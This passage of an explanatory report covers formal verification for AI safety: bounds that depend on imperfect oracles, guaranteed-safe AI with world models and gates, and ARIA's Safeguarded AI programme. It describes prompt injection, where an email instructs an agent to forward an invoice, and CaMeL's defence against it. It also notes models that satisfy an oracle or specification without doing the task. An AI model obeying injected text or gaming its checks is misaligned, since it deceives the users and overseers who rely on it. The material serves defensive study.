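### What the oracle gets wrong

Bounds such as BEAVER's apply to the oracle's verdicts, so the oracle's mistakes affect the bounds. In the privacy task, the oracle cannot distinguish an address the model memorised from one it guessed from the pattern of the five examples, so it counts both as leaks. Nazeri and colleagues used an oracle that flagged any answer naming one of three programs to a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One flagged answer warned that breaking in was illegal and then named Scapy, a general tool for working with network traffic. The same oracle would pass detailed instructions that named none of the three programs.

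The results also depend on the classifier's threshold. In an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the Detoxify score that counts as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. Both figures are sound, but they use different definitions of toxicity. The researchers correctly reply that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles and share the problem, though readers may expect more from a proof than from a benchmark score.

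If the oracle's error rates are known, a bound on its verdicts can be turned into a bound on actual harm. Let v be the probability that the oracle flags an answer, h the probability that an answer is really harmful, and α the share of harmful answers that the oracle misses. The oracle flags at least (1 − α)h of all answers, so v is at least that large and

h ≤ v/(1 − α).

If the oracle flags at most 1% of answers (v) and misses at most 20% of harmful ones (α), then at most 1.25% of answers are harmful. If it misses 90% of harmful answers, the limit rises to 10%. False alarms matter when proving that a model is dangerous, which requires a lower bound on the share of harmful answers, h. If the oracle flags a share f of harmless answers, then h is at least (v − f)/(1 − f), so a flagged rate of 10% with 5% false alarms proves only that at least 5.3% of answers are harmful.

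People can estimate α by labelling examples by hand. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for language-model judges that screen inputs for attacks. It counts how many labelled attacks a judge misses and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the judge's miss rate. When the developer chooses among several instructions for the judge, the method divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound among them, because the best of many candidates may have done well by luck. With 300 attacks, ten candidate instructions and no misses, the bound at 95% overall confidence is 1.75%, compared with 1% for a single instruction fixed in advance.

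The oracle's errors matter more when the failure rate being bounded is very low. In three million trials, an oracle that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 raises about 300 false alarms. People can check those 300 answers by hand, but they can't check the nearly three million unflagged answers for harmful ones that the oracle missed.

The estimate of α also depends on where the labelled examples came from. If a developer trains a model until the oracle stops flagging its answers, the harmful answers that remain are mostly ones the oracle misses. For that model, α may be close to 100%, even if the oracle caught nearly every harmful answer in the labelled set.

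## Proving properties of the system around the model

VALID, the domain-certification algorithm in the previous section, gives a guarantee whose proof depends only on the test that each answer must pass, not on the main model's weights. Developers can apply the same idea to systems that act, such as a machine controller or an agent that sends emails. They treat the network as untrusted, place simpler software between it and the outside world, and prove which actions that software can let through.

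### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a tank of liquid. Each minute it chooses how much heat to add, enough to raise the temperature by h degrees, where h is between 0 and 20. The tank also loses a tenth of its temperature T, so

next temperature = 0.9T + h.

Consider a neural network that controls the heater in a tank whose temperature must never exceed 100 degrees. If the tank is at T degrees and the network's command would add h degrees, the temperature a minute later is 0.9T + h. A gate passes the command to the heater only if this value is at most 90, and otherwise switches the heater off for that minute. A tank that starts at 20 degrees can then never exceed 90, because from any temperature up to 90, a passed command leads to at most 90 and a blocked command leads to 0.9T, which is at most 81. The proof covers every sequence of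 commands, including those from a network trained to overheat the tank.

The example has the three parts that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires. The temperature formula is the world model, the 100-degree limit is the safety specification, and the verifier's job is to produce the argument about the gate. The paper calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that it satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

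Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a network's outputs relate to its inputs. It can check the rule "h is at most 20", but not "the tank does not overheat", because that rule is about an outcome. BEAVER's bounds from the previous section have the same limitation, since they cover what a language model writes and not what happens after someone reads it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

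| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
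| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks represent some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
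| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input given unlimited time |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

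They consider a verifier strong only from level 8 upwards. A high level in one column cannot make up for a low one in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator, and nobody may know how closely the simulator matches the world. Levels can also differ within one system. For example, an engineer might use a rigorous model of the sensors and a much weaker one of the people nearby.

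### Checking a language model's decisions state by state

When a task has few possible states, a program can query the model for its action in each one. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action.

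The tool describes the starting state to the language model in words, asks for an action and extracts it from the reply. It then adds only the states that can follow from that action, and repeats these steps for each of them. Once no new states appear, the decision process has become a chain with fixed probabilities, because the model has chosen an action for each state reached. Storm, an established program for checking such chains, then calculates the exact probability of an unwanted outcome.

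One of the tasks is a frozen lake with 16 cells, four of which are holes. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one, but it moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. If p(s) is the probability of eventually falling in from cell s, then p is 1 at a hole, 0 at the goal and elsewhere

p(s) = Σ Pr(next cell is s′) · p(s′).

For example, if the chosen move leads with equal probability to a hole, to the goal or back to the same cell, then p = 1/3 + p/3, so p = 1/2. Storm solves these equations for all reachable states together.

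Gross and colleagues tested five small open models and compared them with networks trained on each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards):

| Task and unwanted outcome | Language models: probability | Language models: reachable states | Trained network: probability | Trained network: reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 0 for two models, 1 for three | 6–11 | 0 | 252 |
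| Agent falls through the ice | 0 for one model, 0.96–0.98 for four | 4–17 | 0.18 | 14 |
| Trader loses all money and shares | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one, one timed out | 48–691 | 0 | 130 |

Mistral 7B, the model that never fell through the ice, did not solve the task, because it could reach only four cells and any route to the goal passes through at least seven. The published counts match a model that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge, where there are no holes. The specification required only that the agent not fall in, so an agent that never attempts the crossing satisfies it, just as a classifier that always abstains satisfies global robustness.

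In the taxi task, the chains with 11 states also had 11 transitions, so each state had only one successor. Following the taxi for 11 steps would have given the same answer as the model checker. Under two of the models, the taxi never ran out of fuel, but one of these models gave an unusable reply in two of its six states. The tool can fall back on a default action when this happens, so the result applies to the model together with the prompt and the program that reads its replies.

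Verification time depends on the number of reachable states and the speed of the model, not on the model's internal structure. Verifying the trading task, which has 691 states, took 678 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours on the 17 states of the frozen lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on the trading task.

The method also requires the model to give the same answer whenever it is in the same state. Gross and colleagues fix the random seed to ensure this, so their result does not cover a service that samples its answers. Their model also has no memory of earlier steps. For an agent that remembers them, each history counts as a separate state. If a tool can return ten different results at each step, there are a trillion possible histories after twelve steps.

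Temperature is continuous, so no program can list every state of the tank either. The proof instead used a boundary, T = 90, that the system cannot cross. For more complicated systems, a neural network can learn a function that defines such a boundary. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann calls these functions neural certificates and expects AI to do the hard work of finding them while a small trusted program checks them. But the check has to cover every state, so using a large network as the certificate brings back the difficulties of verifying networks.

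### Controlling where an agent's data can go

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email that says "forward the latest invoice to this address". The agent may obey because language models do not reliably distinguish their user's commands from other text they read.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what such text can do. Suppose a user writes, "Send the sales report to the address in Anna's last email." One language model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report. An interpreter (ordinary software) runs the program. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email's text to a second language model, which returns an address but cannot use any tools.

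Text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without seeing the email. But the text can still make the second model return an attacker's address. The interpreter therefore records where every value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each use of a tool. If the policy allows the sales report to go only to people who already have access to it, the attacker's address fails the check, and the interpreter stops or asks the user.

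So whatever the email contains, the agent makes only the tool calls that the program written from the user's request specifies and the policy permits. This holds regardless of how either language model works, provided that the interpreter has no relevant bugs, the policy is right and the user's own request is trustworthy.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents that use email, banking and similar tools. The same kind of agent without protection completed 84%. Some of the loss is inherent in the design, because CaMeL prevents an email from determining the agent's steps, and a request such as "do everything on the to-do list in this email" requires that.

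The guarantee covers actions but not the content of answers. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, text on that page can still make the summary false without breaking any policy. Someone also has to write the policies, and strict ones require the user's approval often. Users who see many approval requests may stop reading them.

CaMeL needs no model of Anna or the attacker because its specification covers how data moves inside software. An email that satisfies every policy can still do harm once someone reads it, and ruling that out would require a model of the world outside that software.

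### People, biology and harms without a definition

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover would not fail because of bugs, but the guarantee did not cover the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating the software risk would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

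His main example is a proof that a given DNA sequence cannot harm people. He argues that this would require simulating a virus's effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data about the body. Researchers at Google spent several years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, noting that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

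A reader's comment on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. The comment is right about one of their examples, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof concerns only the machine and needs no model of the human body. However, the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that is not yet on the list. Their paper also proposes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies in full to this system, because its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease.

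Other harms lack even an agreed definition. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context, and that a chatbot's developer cannot know where a user will post an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, and that proving it never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers can define a simpler proxy for harm, but a system that optimises against the proxy may find outputs that satisfy it and still do damage.

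The most useful response to the difficulty of writing a specification for a neural network is to write one for the whole system instead. Nobody can write a formula for the camera images that show a pedestrian, but in a world model a pedestrian is an object with a position, and "the car never touches a pedestrian" becomes a condition on the positions of the car and the pedestrian. This solves the specification problem, but the camera system's miss rate still has to be measured in tests.

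The same approach can deal with human behaviour without predicting it. The world model includes everything a person might do, and the verifier must prove safety for each possibility. For example, the model could allow pedestrians to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the car needs two seconds to stop, the proof holds only if the car slows down whenever someone stands within six metres of its path. On many city streets, such a car would hardly move. Because a conservative model can make the system useless even as it makes the proof trustworthy, the approach works best where there are few people or their possible actions are limited.

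Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if advanced AI is dangerous, because an AI system could reliably carry out complicated plans only if it could predict their effects. This does not follow, because an AI system needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every action the system might take. The AI system's predictions may also exist only in weights that nobody can audit. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then challenge those assumptions, although they may still be false.

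### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a repair leaves the tank's heater twice as strong as the world model assumes. At 77 degrees, the gate passes a command of 20 because it calculates a next temperature of 89.3, but the tank reaches 109.3. The proof is still correct for the world model, which no longer matches the tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps, the system should be safe in reality with probability at least

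(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error probability of one in a thousand, the formula gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Keeping it at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an error probability of about one in 100,000. The formula also assumes a known ε, and finding ε poses the same difficulty as finding a limit on distribution shift.

Proponents therefore add a monitor that compares each observation with the world model's prediction. In the tank, a command of 20 at 20 degrees should lead to 38 degrees, but the stronger heater produces 58. The monitor detects the difference after one minute, while the temperature is still far below the limit, and can switch the heater off. But if the fault first occurs at 77 degrees, the first reading that reveals it is 109, already over the limit. Monitoring works for errors it can detect before they do damage, but it doesn't help with an action that can't be undone,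 such as publishing a dangerous DNA sequence.

Switching the model off is not always safe either. A car at motorway speed needs a second controller to bring it to a stop, and that controller needs its own proof, ideally one that assumes less about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again, which shortens the period that the proof has to cover.

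A correct proof may still apply to a different system from the one in use. Ammann lists this as an open problem, since anyone who did not produce the proof needs a reason to believe it applies to the product they are using. For example, someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see whether the company has left the gate switched on.

### The British programme changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and Nora Ammann has since succeeded him as director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers", of which the gate on the tank is a small example.

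In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose and moved the money to software tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon. In a May 2026 plan, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society's systems harder to attack.

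ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, but projects already under way will finish. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI advanced faster than the organisers had projected and that powerful models with dangerous uses have become openly available, contrary to an assumption in the original plan. It lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, offers further teams £2.5–3.5 million each, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

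Most of this work uses AI to prove things about software, not to prove that an AI system behaves safely. A verified firewall resists attacks within its specification, whether from people or AI, but it doesn't limit what an AI system does elsewhere. Verifying energy grids, supply chains and other physical systems remains a long-term aim. The change fits Dickson's argument that formal verification works for programs but is hard to apply to the world around them. ARIA, however, attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to a failure of the original approach.

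### What cheaper proofs change

Verified software is rare because verification takes so much work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. Ammann notes that the effort of proof has scaled poorly with program size. She also notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood repeated attacks by experts on real systems that used them, including a crewed helicopter.

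AI can reduce this effort by writing the proofs. Proofs are hard to find but can be checked mechanically, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checking program needs only a few hundred lines of code. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, so the user has to trust the checker and the statement being proved, but not the model.

Such systems already produce new mathematics. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, answered a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Erdős asked whether a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! for infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n where a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. The literal question has a trivial answer, because the two expressions are equal when a = n. The proved theorem excludes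 this case by keeping a and b well below n, which is presumably what Erdős meant, but Lean would also have accepted a proof of the trivial version.

Software has the same problem. Suppose a developer asks for a verified sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could prove that it does in a few lines. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine.

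Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI can help with that work too, by finding cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. The two sorting specifications, for example, disagree about whether an empty output is correct for the input (3, 1), and any programmer can see which specification is right. The method depends on people being able to judge such cases. They can do this for sorting and often for rules about who may read a file, but much less reliably for the effects of a new molecule or a political message.

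Easier proofs therefore help most where the specification is already clear. Developers could verify the gate around a controller, or an interpreter like CaMeL's, which users currently have to trust. In some cases they could replace the network altogether with verified code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly. Unlike addition, however, most tasks people train networks for have no exact definition. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but argues that such software cannot replace work on the safety of general AI systems, partly because developers who gave up general systems for verified tools would fall behind their competitors.

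In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include proofs, but it can also rely on test results and expert judgement, so no program can check the whole argument the way Lean checks a proof.
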